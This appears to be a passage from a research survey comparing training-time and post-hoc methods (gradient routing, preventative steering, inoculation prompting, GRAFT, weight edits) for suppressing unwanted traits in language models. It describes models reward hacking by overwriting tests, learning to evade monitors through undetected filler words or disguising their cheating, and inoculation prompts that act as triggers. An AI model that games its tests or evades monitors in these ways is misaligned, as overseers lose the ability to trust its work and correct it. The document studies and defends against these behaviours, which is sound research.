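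The models are also small. The largest trained with gradient routing had 5 billion parameters, and DETER's largest had about 1 billion. The trends with size are encouraging, but each comparison is between models of the same size. A much larger model might infer part of a missing subject from related ones. The chess models described earlier give reason for concern, since their general skill let them learn replies to check quickly.

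Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and Cloud and colleagues point out that a filter broad enough to exclude all of it would leave the model useless for biology. They think routing could offer a better compromise by isolating a narrower set of skills, but they don't expect it to avoid the conflict. In experiments, routing also harmed related knowledge. On subjects related to biology, SGTM had the same effect as training with 38% less compute. In the largest DETER model, the loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than in the unfiltered model, while filtering alone raised it by 0.44.

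All of these methods also need text that a developer can label by subject. No such text exists for flattery or cheating, which often arise later, when training rewards a model's own answers. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) therefore applies the masks during reinforcement learning.

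## Keeping a behavior from being learned in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers may show an unwanted trait alongside the skill the developer wants to teach. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and each training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely, even if they scored well by cheating.

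Fine-tuning a model on harmful behavior in one subject can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects as well, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) gives the example of fine-tuning on reckless advice about extreme sports.

### Penalties that teach evasion

A developer can look for the unwanted behavior with a monitor, which is a program or second model that reads each answer. The simplest use is to lower the reward of every answer the monitor flags, but answers in which it misses the behavior keep their original reward.

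In an example from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, a small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns a reward of 1.0, and a flaw in the reward function adds 0.1 for filler words such as "actually" and "indeed". A monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed", and each flagged answer loses 10 points.

| Answer | Reward | Reward after penalty |
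|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The answer with "indeed" now earns the most reward, and the trained model used that word consistently. In six such tasks, leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalizing them also failed to stop the kind of cheating that went undetected.

Monitors used in practice are more sophisticated than a list of words, but models can learn to evade them too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. When a language model judged the answers, the trained model more often surrounded its cheating with explanations and printed test results. When a classifier was applied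 to its activations, the model first used kinds of cheating that the classifier already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the classifier missed more.

The pattern of a monitor's errors mattered more than their number. Simulated monitors that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time worked at least as well as realistic monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because the model can't exploit random errors. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also encouraged more evasion. Even so, Wong and colleagues used penalties to eliminate nearly all the invented facts that a badly designed reward had encouraged in biographies. For this they used a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training problems.

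### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduce how much of an unwanted trait a model learns, without a monitor during training. In preventative steering, the developer adds a steering vector for the trait throughout fine-tuning. In inoculation prompting, the developer puts a prompt such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" before the training examples. The vector or prompt makes the model display the trait without any change to its weights, so training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer removes the vector or prompt afterward.

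A model with one weight shows how this works. Suppose the training examples display a trait at strength 1, the weight contributes w to the trait's strength in the model, and the vector or prompt contributes s. The loss is ½(w + s − 1)², and its gradient with respect to w is w + s − 1. The developer removes the vector or prompt after training, so the trait's strength in the finished model is the final value of w.

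| Starting weight | Outside supply s | Gradient at the start | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The weight learns the whole trait when there is no outside supply and none of it when the supply is 1. With a supply of more than 1, training pushes the weight in the opposite direction. The last row shows that the same method can reduce a trait the model already has.

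To look for these effects, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. They measured the cosine similarity between the direction of training and the direction for "evil" in the model's activations. It was 0.012 without a defense, 0.002 with inoculation prompts and −0.021 with preventative steering. The prompts therefore nearly stopped the push toward the trait, while steering reversed it.

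Both defenses worked about equally well on a fresh model. Its score for "evil", on a scale from 0 to 100, was 91.7 after undefended training, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with prompts. Steering worked much better on a model that was already malicious. After further training on the same kind of data, that model's score was 61 points lower with steering than without a defense, but only 0.7 points lower with prompts. The prompts had so little effect partly because the researchers rotated among three of them. A single fixed prompt worked better, though still much less well than steering.

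Stronger settings stopped the trait almost completely but also blocked harmless learning. The researchers tested this with malicious answers written entirely in capitals, from which the model should have learned to write in capitals without becoming malicious. Even at the moderate settings above, the model used capitals only about half as much as an undefended model.

The one-weight model is only part of the explanation. It predicts that deleting the gradient's component along the trait direction will prevent the trait, but the score still reached 89.6 after one round of training, compared with 90.0 normally. Forcing that component to point away from the trait kept the score at 0.5, so the direction matters, but training can also produce the trait in other ways. Random vectors and neutral prompts gave almost no protection, so adding something unusual during training isn't enough.

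The defenses' effectiveness also varied between models and traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts lowered the score for "evil" to 0.9, while steering left it at 55.8. For hallucination (stating invented information as fact), steering lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Grant and colleagues recommend checking the direction of the gradient before training. This check takes little compute and often predicts whether a vector will help, but it failed for the hallucination vector, which reversed the gradient but barely changed the behavior.

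### New facts and harmless data

Training a model on true facts can also increase hallucination. A fact the model hasn't learned resembles an invented one, so training on it may teach the model to state other things it hasn't learned. In 2025, the researchers who introduced preventative steering tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about recent events, each presented through 20 differently worded questions. Its accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more.

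Both run-time and preventative steering could bring hallucination back to its original level. With run-time steering, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% and MMLU scores dropped substantially, while with preventative steering, accuracy was 79% and MMLU scores hardly changed.

Developers often don't know whether their data will teach an unwanted trait, so they might want to use preventative steering as a precaution. The same researchers tested this on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself. Preventative steering had a negligible effect on MMLU and reduced the model's existing sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and hallucination to about zero.

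### Side effects on refusal

MMLU doesn't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this in three models. They fine-tuned each model on answers that showed either hallucination or sycophancy, and increased the steering strength from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for hallucination as percentages. Harmful compliance is the share of requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for which the attack succeeded.

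| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

Steering reduced harmful compliance by 39 to 85 percentage points but left most of the hallucination in place. Most of the safety improvement came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Part of the explanation may be that training on the hallucination data weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests, and steering may mostly have prevented this damage. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after training on that data, but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data.

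The improvement didn't extend to every kind of harmful request. On XSTest, another collection of unsafe prompts, compliance leveled off at roughly 25 to 30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37 to 43% in the larger one.

Steering against sycophancy reduced the trait more in two of the three models, but its effects on safety were mixed. They differed between benchmarks, so a developer who ran only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Llama's harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. In Qwen2.5-14B, harmful compliance stayed at 48% on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest.

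Tang and colleagues state that MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the strength, but their Llama scores range from 58.0% to 62.9%, a difference of 4.9 points. The effect on general knowledge may therefore be larger than they suggest. Each result also comes from a single training run.

It isn't clear why preventative steering controlled hallucination so much better in the experiment on new facts. That experiment steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues and Grant and colleagues each steered only one. The training data also differed, and true but unfamiliar facts probably encourage hallucination less than answers full of invented facts.

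### Prompts that become triggers

Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production training.

Its main weakness is that the model may learn to display the trait only when the prompt resembles the training prompt. A user can then bring the trait back, sometimes by accident, by typing a similar prompt. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt with the opposite meaning, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring it back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with a special "quarantine" token. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model became more misaligned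 when the prompt merely mentioned a quarantine mode.

One remedy is to teach the model more precisely when the trait applies. The stratified version in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) does this by adding clean examples under neutral prompts, unrelated prompts and negations of the inoculation prompt. In Africa and Holmes's tests, it preserved useful traits well, but users could still trigger the unwanted trait by typing the inoculation prompt.

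They therefore replaced the prompt with a new token that users can't type. They first trained only this token's vectors to represent the trait, then used the token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before release. On the sports task, typing the English prompt made Qwen3.6-27B give misaligned answers in 32% of cases after stratified inoculation, but in only 0.1% after inoculation with the token.

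The method still only suppresses the trait, which returned when the researchers put the token back. Prompts found by automated search also restored much of the trait in Gemma-4-31B and some in OLMo-3.1-32B, but not in Qwen. The method failed on two other tasks, involving sycophancy and harassment, even without such attacks. Africa and Holmes tested only prompts and expect that someone with access to the weights could undo the protection.

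### Inoculation with an adapter

Inoculation prompting also works poorly if no prompt can make the model display the trait. The model may refuse, or the trait may be a skill it doesn't yet have. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small set of added LoRA weights. The developer

1. trains the adapter on examples that display only the unwanted trait,
2. freezes it while training a second adapter on the real data, which display both wanted and unwanted traits, and
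3. deletes the first adapter and releases the model with the second.

In one experiment, the training data consisted of French answers written in a cipher, and the aim was to teach the model French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the original model write in the cipher, so inoculation prompting failed. With the inoculation adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher.

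Across nine experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved wanted traits less well than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Two versions that adjust the adapter's influence for each input preserved more but suppressed less. The averages were too uncertain to show how large the advantage over older methods is. The basic adapter produced no new triggers in the three experiments that tested for them, probably because any association with the adapter becomes useless once the developer deletes the adapter. A random adapter gave no protection, so the adapter has to encode the trait.

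### GRAFT

Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), from October 2026, also trains two adapters and deletes one. Unlike an inoculation adapter, GRAFT's adapter for unwanted behavior is trained during the main training run, and a monitor selects which answers update it.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every MLP layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the wanted behavior and the forget adapter the unwanted behavior. At each training step, the model answers each question several times with both adapters on, and the monitor checks the answers. The model also trains, with the forget adapter off, on an anchor task that ideally offers no way to cheat.

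| Answers | Adapters on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | Both |
| Main task, flagged | Both | Forget adapter only, with its gradient doubled |
| Anchor task | Retain adapter only | Retain adapter only |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter, so the anchor task has to teach the retain adapter to work alone.

The monitor determines which adapters an answer updates but never changes the answer's reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding a hack from the monitor. Doubling the gradient for flagged answers is also meant to avoid encouraging the model to hide hacks. Flagged answers update only one of the two adapters, so without the doubling they would have less influence on the model, much as if the monitor had lowered their reward.

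GRAFT also changes how training compares answers. The usual method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), computes an advantage for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRAFT subtracts the average over the unflagged answers only:

advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged answers) / standard deviation of all rewards

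Suppose a group contains a flagged hack with a reward of 1, an honest success with a reward of 1, and two honest failures with a reward of 0. The standard deviation is 0.5. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.5, so the honest answers have advantages of 1, −1 and −1. With the hack left out, these advantages would push the retain adapter away from honest behavior more than toward it. GRAFT instead subtracts the honest answers' average reward, 1/3, which gives them advantages of 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, and these sum to zero.

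### Results on a number puzzle

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number, using each of several given numbers once. For example, 44, 19 and 35 add up to 98. The model had to return a solution and a test file, and it earned the reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by writing a test that accepts anything, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only tests that accept anything.

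Without a defense, the model cheated this way on most puzzles. With a reward penalty, it stopped, but it removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have believed the model was honest.

With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were on, but in only 1.6% after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. The starting model cheated in 4.7%. The researchers report that the share of puzzles solved honestly rose by roughly 16 percentage points, although a table in their appendix shows a larger rise, from 60.2% to 79.2%. Training both adapters on every answer and then deleting one produced about the same gain, but the model still cheated in 22% of its answers, so GRAFT's lower cheating rate came from routing rather than from deletion alone.

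Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating less than GRAFT did, and the models trained with them solved fewer puzzles. But when cheating was impossible on half the puzzles, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. In that setup, the model could keep learning to solve puzzles honestly even if it cheated whenever it had the chance.

The researchers also tested the trained models on two sets of programming tasks in a similar format. In the table, cheating is the sum of the five types they counted, and all figures are percentages.

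| Training method | HumanEval: solved | HumanEval: cheating | LeetCode: tests passed | LeetCode: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.5 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| No defense | 44.6 | 29.2 | 19.5 | 62.9 |
| Reward penalty | 70.7 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 39.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 61.1 | 6.0 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| Preventative steering | 36.3 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 42.6 |
| GRAFT | 68.9 | 1.2 | 31.3 | 9.9 |
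| Anchor task only | 75.1 | 0.7 | 46.4 | 8.8 |

GRAFT was the only method trained on the puzzle that didn't increase cheating on these tasks. Training on the anchor task alone did even better, but that task consisted of LeetCode problems, so the model had already trained on problems like those in the test. Anchor training helped only slightly on the puzzle itself. A developer who has a similar task without loopholes should therefore try training on it alone before adding GRAFT.

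### Smaller and larger models

The researchers also tried GRAFT on a model with 135 million parameters and six toy tasks, including the questions about bananas. In each task, the monitor missed some forms of cheating. Reward penalties led to high rates of undetected cheating. GRAFT produced the least cheating overall and still improved performance on the tasks, though penalties often taught the intended task better. When GRAFT was used without the anchor training, performance fell to near zero on two tasks and below the starting level on a third.

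GRAFT often reduced cheating considerably even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheating it could detect.

In one test, researchers trained Qwen3-32B with supervised fine-tuning on recordings of stronger models working on programming tasks. Half the recordings showed cheating, and the researchers labeled only a fifth of these. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the one trained on filtered data.

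The advantage was much less clear without the prompt, because most methods then kept cheating below about 5%. The researchers trained only one model per method. They note that a model that won't cheat when told to isn't following instructions, which may be undesirable in practice.

### Why GRAFT may work

GRAFT doesn't block updates from undetected cheating, yet the retain adapter learns surprisingly little of it. The researchers suggest three reasons, which may apply together.

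- *Less exploration.* A model that already earns the full reward through detectable cheating gains little from finding other ways to cheat. This fits the number puzzle, where the undetectable kinds never became common. It can't explain the result for Qwen3-32B, which learned from fixed recordings.
- *Inoculation.* Once the forget adapter makes cheating likely, another example of cheating causes only a small update. But GRAFT did better than a fixed inoculation adapter in the test with Qwen3-32B, so this is probably not the whole explanation.
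- *Absorption.* The forget adapter may absorb part of each update from undetected cheating, as the reserved weights do in pretraining. The direct evidence is weak, because the sizes of the gradients in the toy tasks didn't clearly separate the two adapters.

The inoculation and absorption explanations hold only if detected and undetected cheating have something in common. In an addition task, GRAFT worked when the monitor missed answers that contained only "actually", "exactly" or "quite". When the researchers reversed which words the monitor detected, the trained model cheated about 60% of the time. A developer can't easily check in advance whether the two kinds of cheating have something in common, since nobody has examples of cheating that the monitor has never caught.

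GRAFT can also fail because the model cheats too much during training. In one version of a sorting task, copying the unsorted list earned so much reward that the model always copied it. It produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce, so the retain adapter never learned to sort. A reward penalty did slightly better because it made some attempts to sort worthwhile. The forget adapter may also learn part of the useful skill, which the model then loses when the developer deletes that adapter.

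### An outside test

Africa and Holmes compared GRAFT with inoculation methods on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In the sports task, the training answers contained reckless advice, which the models shouldn't learn, and historical background, which they should. The table gives the average danger score of ordinary answers (from 0 to 1), the average share of answers that were misaligned after a user typed the English inoculation prompt or a close variant, and the share of answers that kept the historical background.

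| Method | Danger | Misaligned with prompt | Background: Qwen | Background: Gemma | Background: OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.69 | 32% | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Inoculation prompt | 0.30 | 29% | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.29 | 18% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.17 | 21% | 96% | 77% | 49% |
| New token | 0.15 | 2% | 99% | 89% | 49% |
| GRAFT | 0.09 | 0% | 89% | 13% | 76% |

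GRAFT was best at containing the reckless advice, but in Gemma it also lost most of the historical background. The harmful answers included both, so deleting the forget adapter probably removed some of each. GRAFT failed in three of the 23 combinations of task and model, while the new token never failed. The inoculation adapter lost nearly all the background in every model, a much worse result than expected from Riché and colleagues' own averages.

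This comparison doesn't test GRAFT's main advantage. GRAFT is designed for cases in which the monitor misses some of the unwanted behavior, but Africa and Holmes labeled every harmful example. When labels are complete and the useful trait matters most, the new token looks like the better choice.

### Replacing labels with steering vectors

GRAFT still needs a monitor that can detect some of the cheating. In 2026 another researcher tried to work without a monitor by computing a steering vector from about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions. The researcher planned to send updates that resembled cheating to a disposable adapter.

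The first version seemed to work perfectly, but so did an unrelated vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves. The researcher had added cheating solutions from another model to speed up training, so almost any meaningful direction could separate those solutions from the trained model's own answers. When the trained model produced all the answers itself, none of the vectors identified cheating precisely enough.

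The researcher then used the vector only to set the starting weights of two adapters, one tilted toward cheating and the other away from it, and let both learn from every answer. With both adapters, the model cheated in 52.9% of its answers. Removing the one tilted toward cheating lowered the rate to 19.5%, a reduction of about 63%. But in a control run with the tilts reversed, the final rate was 22%, only slightly higher. Most of the reduction may therefore have come from splitting the learning between two adapters and deleting one, rather than from the vector.

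## Studies that compare the options directly

A developer with a finished model can steer it, edit its weights or fine-tune it. Several studies have tested at least two of these options on the same models, though most measure how well a method adds a behavior, not how well it removes one.

### Adding a concept

An early large comparison came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

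score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 2, 1 and 1 points on the three scales has an overall score of 1.2, and an answer that gets 0 on any of the three scales has an overall score of 0. If a vector fills an answer with mentions of bridges but ruins its grammar, the answer therefore scores 0. The table shows averages over the two layers.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
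|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | Input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a trained low-rank function) | Activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | Weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | Activations | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 |

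Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. But they counted LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it changes activations at run time and leaves the weights unchanged. Training the intervention on example answers seems to have mattered more than whether it acted on activations or weights.

The benchmark also tested how well each direction detects a concept in a text, and the directions that did this well were not always good for steering. Difference of means was the best at detection but steered poorly. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

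The gap has narrowed since. Four months later, some of the same researchers introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), described by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. RePS trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added at a random strength, training favors the answer with the concept. With the vector's direction d projected out, it favors the ordinary answer. The projection is one-sided:

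h − max(0, d·h)d

With d = (0.6, 0.8), this turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), as ordinary projection does. It leaves (−2, 1) unchanged, because that activation's component along d is already negative.

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a RePS vector scored 0.89, compared with 0.32 for difference of means in the original benchmark. The researchers also trained LoRA and LoReFT on the same objective, and the ranking depended on model size. LoRA did slightly better than vectors in Gemma-2-2B, but in Gemma-3-27B the vector scored 1.27, LoRA 0.98 and LoReFT 0.44. Prompting still scored highest in the 27B model, at 1.55. The researchers suggest that a more thorough search for settings might have helped LoRA and LoReFT.

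A single score also hides whether a method failed to add the concept or spoiled the answer. Xu and colleagues separated the two by comparing the probabilities P₁ and P₂ of two prepared answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite:

preference = log(P₁ / P₂)

utility = log((P₁ + P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂))

If the probabilities are 3% and 1%, preference is 1.1 and utility is −3.2. If steering changes them to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference rises to 2.2 but utility falls to −4.6, because the model now favors the trait more strongly but is less likely to give either sensible answer. All three kinds of intervention produced similar curves. Preference at first rose in proportion to the strength of the intervention and then leveled off, while utility was highest near zero strength.

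### Steering compared with prompts

Wu and colleagues also used their vectors to suppress concepts. They rewrote requests to call for a concept, then tried to keep it out of the answer by subtracting its vector or by adding an instruction to avoid it. In a second test, with 20 concepts that a program can check for, the user's request told the model to ignore that instruction. Scores again run from 0 to 2, but answers now earn the concept points for leaving the concept out.

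| Method | Gemma-3-12B, ordinary test | Gemma-3-12B, attack | Gemma-3-27B, ordinary test | Gemma-3-27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the request | 1.30 | 0.43 | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| Instruction after the request | – | 0.17 | – | 0.14 |
| Vector, ordinary training loss | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.04 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.73 |

The instruction worked better than the vector on ordinary requests but worse under attack. Larger models were easier to attack when they relied on an instruction, because they also follow the attacker's instructions more faithfully. The two tests used different concepts, so we can't tell from the scores how much less effective either method became under attack.

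The advantage also depended on the layer and the attack. In Gemma-2-9B, the RePS vector scored 0.95 under attack at layer 20 but only 0.52 at layer 31. Against long prompts full of examples that break the rule, the vector did about as well as an instruction placed after the request. Wu and colleagues didn't test suppression with LoRA, and their attackers could only write prompts.

Si and colleagues looked at a wider range of side effects in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their survey describes weight edits, but they did not test these because the technique mainly targets toxic text. They compared activation editing with prompts and with methods that adjust the token scores. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are percentages except the MT-Bench grade, which is out of 10.

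| Method | Harmful requests refused | Truthfulness test | MT-Bench | MMLU | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 30.7 | 7.5 | 45.4 | 58.0 |
| Safety prompt | 97.5 | 36.1 | 7.9 | 28.4 | 5.5 |
| Refusal vector | 85.5 | 29.7 | 6.8 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| Sycophancy vector | 99.0 | 33.5 | 4.8 | 45.4 | 19.5 |
| ROSE (adjusted token scores) | 83.0 | 44.8 | 7.8 | 28.5 | 14.0 |

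The sycophancy vector, meant to make the model more truthful, had its largest effects on safety and writing quality, and the damage did not show up in MMLU scores. In Mistral-7B, the same kind of vector lowered the MT-Bench grade from 8.2 to 1.7 while MMLU stayed at 55.6%. The safety prompt, by contrast, brought Llama's MMLU score close to chance but slightly improved its longer answers.

Some of the safety figures are misleading because the test counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. With another activation method, designed to reduce bias, Llama refused only 7% of harmful requests, but its MT-Bench grade was 1.0, so it was probably writing gibberish. Si and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier papers without tuning them for each model, which may explain why the refusal vector made Llama refuse less often. No method or combination they tried improved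 safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects.

### Steering compared with weight edits

Two studies from 2026 do compare steering with weight edits. The method introduced by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, uses a steering vector to decide which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit. For each one, it computes the cosine g between the steering vector and the component's average output. The edit has the same form as a stored projection, but its strength λ differs between components:

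λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

ρ and α control how many components the edit changes and by how much. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component with g = 0.1 stays unchanged, one with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.5, and one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.5. So the edit amplifies components that promote the behavior and weakens those that oppose it.

Sun and colleagues tested both steering and an edit as ways to make models refuse harmful requests inside jailbreaks. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally refused 49.9% of these requests and 60.1% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Steering raised these figures to 60.5% and 65.8%, while the edit raised them to 88.1% and 66.4%. The edit increased refusals of harmful requests much more than steering did, with about the same increase in overrefusal.

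In Llama-2-70B-Chat, the edit raised the refusal rate from 66.6% to 97.0% but lowered average accuracy on three general tests from 51.8% to 35.7%. Steering at a strength that lowered accuracy about as much, to 37.9%, produced a refusal rate of 79.4%.

The study also included fine-tuning on the examples used to compute the vectors. Full fine-tuning increased refusal, but often made models reject harmless requests too. Rank-one LoRA had almost no effect. This comparison gives the edit an advantage, because a few examples chosen to find a direction make a poor training set.

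AlphaEdit, which was designed to correct facts, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 49.9% to only 50.3%. It changed the MLP in just one layer, whereas Steer2Edit could change components throughout the network. So two weight edits can differ more from each other than either differs from steering. Most of these experiments strengthened a wanted behavior, but one reduced an unwanted behavior, long-winded reasoning, which Steer2Edit shortened by 12.2% more than the best steering method at equal accuracy.

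The other study aimed at unwanted behavior from the start. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, wanted models to stop obeying orders to lie and orders to give sexist answers. They wrote pairs of prompts that ask for the bad or the good behavior on the same question, and measured how active each input of a layer is under both. If an input's average activity is n₁ under the bad instruction and n₂ under the good one, each weight W that multiplies this input gets the score

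s = |W| (v·n₁ − (1 − v)·n₂)

In the experiments on lying, v was 0.27, so the score was positive only if the input was about 2.7 times as active under the bad instruction. The method then rescales the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix, which shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their signs, depending on the setting. The edits in the table needed as few as 25 pairs of prompts and no gradients. The figures are percentages, averaged over five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

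| Method | Honest answers, LIARS' BENCH | Honest answers, AI Liar | Sexist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| Instruction to behave well | 77.4 | 53.8 | 30.2 |
| Steering at one layer | 78.7 | 74.8 | 50.9 |
| Weight edit | 84.9 | 79.4 | 24.3 |
| Weight edit and instruction | – | – | 11.9 |

For honesty, the edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically clear in only three of the five models. The edit also made four models 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to write false statements for legitimate reasons, such as fiction. It had no effect on lies that a model tells because the situation rewards them. The edit against sexism lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

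In a separate experiment, the researchers used 200 pairs of prompts in each of seven formats to test whether an intervention built from one format works in others. On single-turn formats other than the one used to build the intervention, four models answered honestly an average of 95.8% of the time with the edit and 83.4% with steering. Much of that gap comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which answered honestly 97.0% of the time with the edit and 63.5% with steering. The average gap for the other three models was about 5 points.

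In multi-turn conversations, the edit helped Llama and Qwen but made Phi and Falcon less honest. Results also varied between languages. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues didn't compare the edit with fine-tuning, which they regard as requiring a different level of resources, and they assume that the attacker can't change the weights.

They also caution that their format experiment doesn't isolate the effect of working on weights, because it compared edits across all layers with steering at one layer. When they steered several layers in a further test, steering still trailed editing by 4 to 5 points. But storing a change in the weights can't be an advantage in itself, since a stored projection produces the same outputs as one applied at run time. Both of these editing methods select individual heads, neurons or weights, which more likely explains their success. Steering methods that select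 parts of the activation might benefit too.

### Fine-tuning that adds a steering vector

Interventions on weights and on activations are also less distinct than their names suggest. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning sometimes does little more than add a steering vector. They studied models that draw conclusions their training examples never state. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many invented situations may later describe itself as a risk-taker.

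They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on the MLP of a single layer. The LoRA weights add ΔWx to the layer's output, and with the rank of 64 that the researchers used, this addition could point in many different directions. They recorded it for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line, so the update amounted to

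ΔWx ≈ s(x)v

where v is one fixed direction and s(x) is a number. If s(x) is the same for every input, this is ordinary steering.

To check, the researchers extracted v from the LoRA weights and added it to the original model. This reproduced part of the learned behavior, although the results were more variable. Vectors they trained directly did at least as well as LoRA, except in a task with a hidden trigger, where neither method generalized properly. In that task, a vector added to every prompt still made the model take risks only when the trigger was present. The vector may change which tokens the attention heads attend to, so that it has an effect only if the trigger is in the prompt.

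In such cases, gradients changed the weights in a way that works like a shift in the activations. This fits the earlier explanation of preventative steering. If fine-tuning would mainly teach the model a vector, supplying a similar vector during training leaves less for the weights to learn. The finding also suggests that a developer could cancel some fine-tuned behaviors by subtracting the vector at run time, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

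The finding comes from one model and a few tasks, each involving a single concept that the model probably already represented. In two of the tasks, the directly trained vector acted only on the tokens of a code name. The finding probably would not extend to a task that requires learning a thousand unrelated facts, since a single vector could hardly store them.

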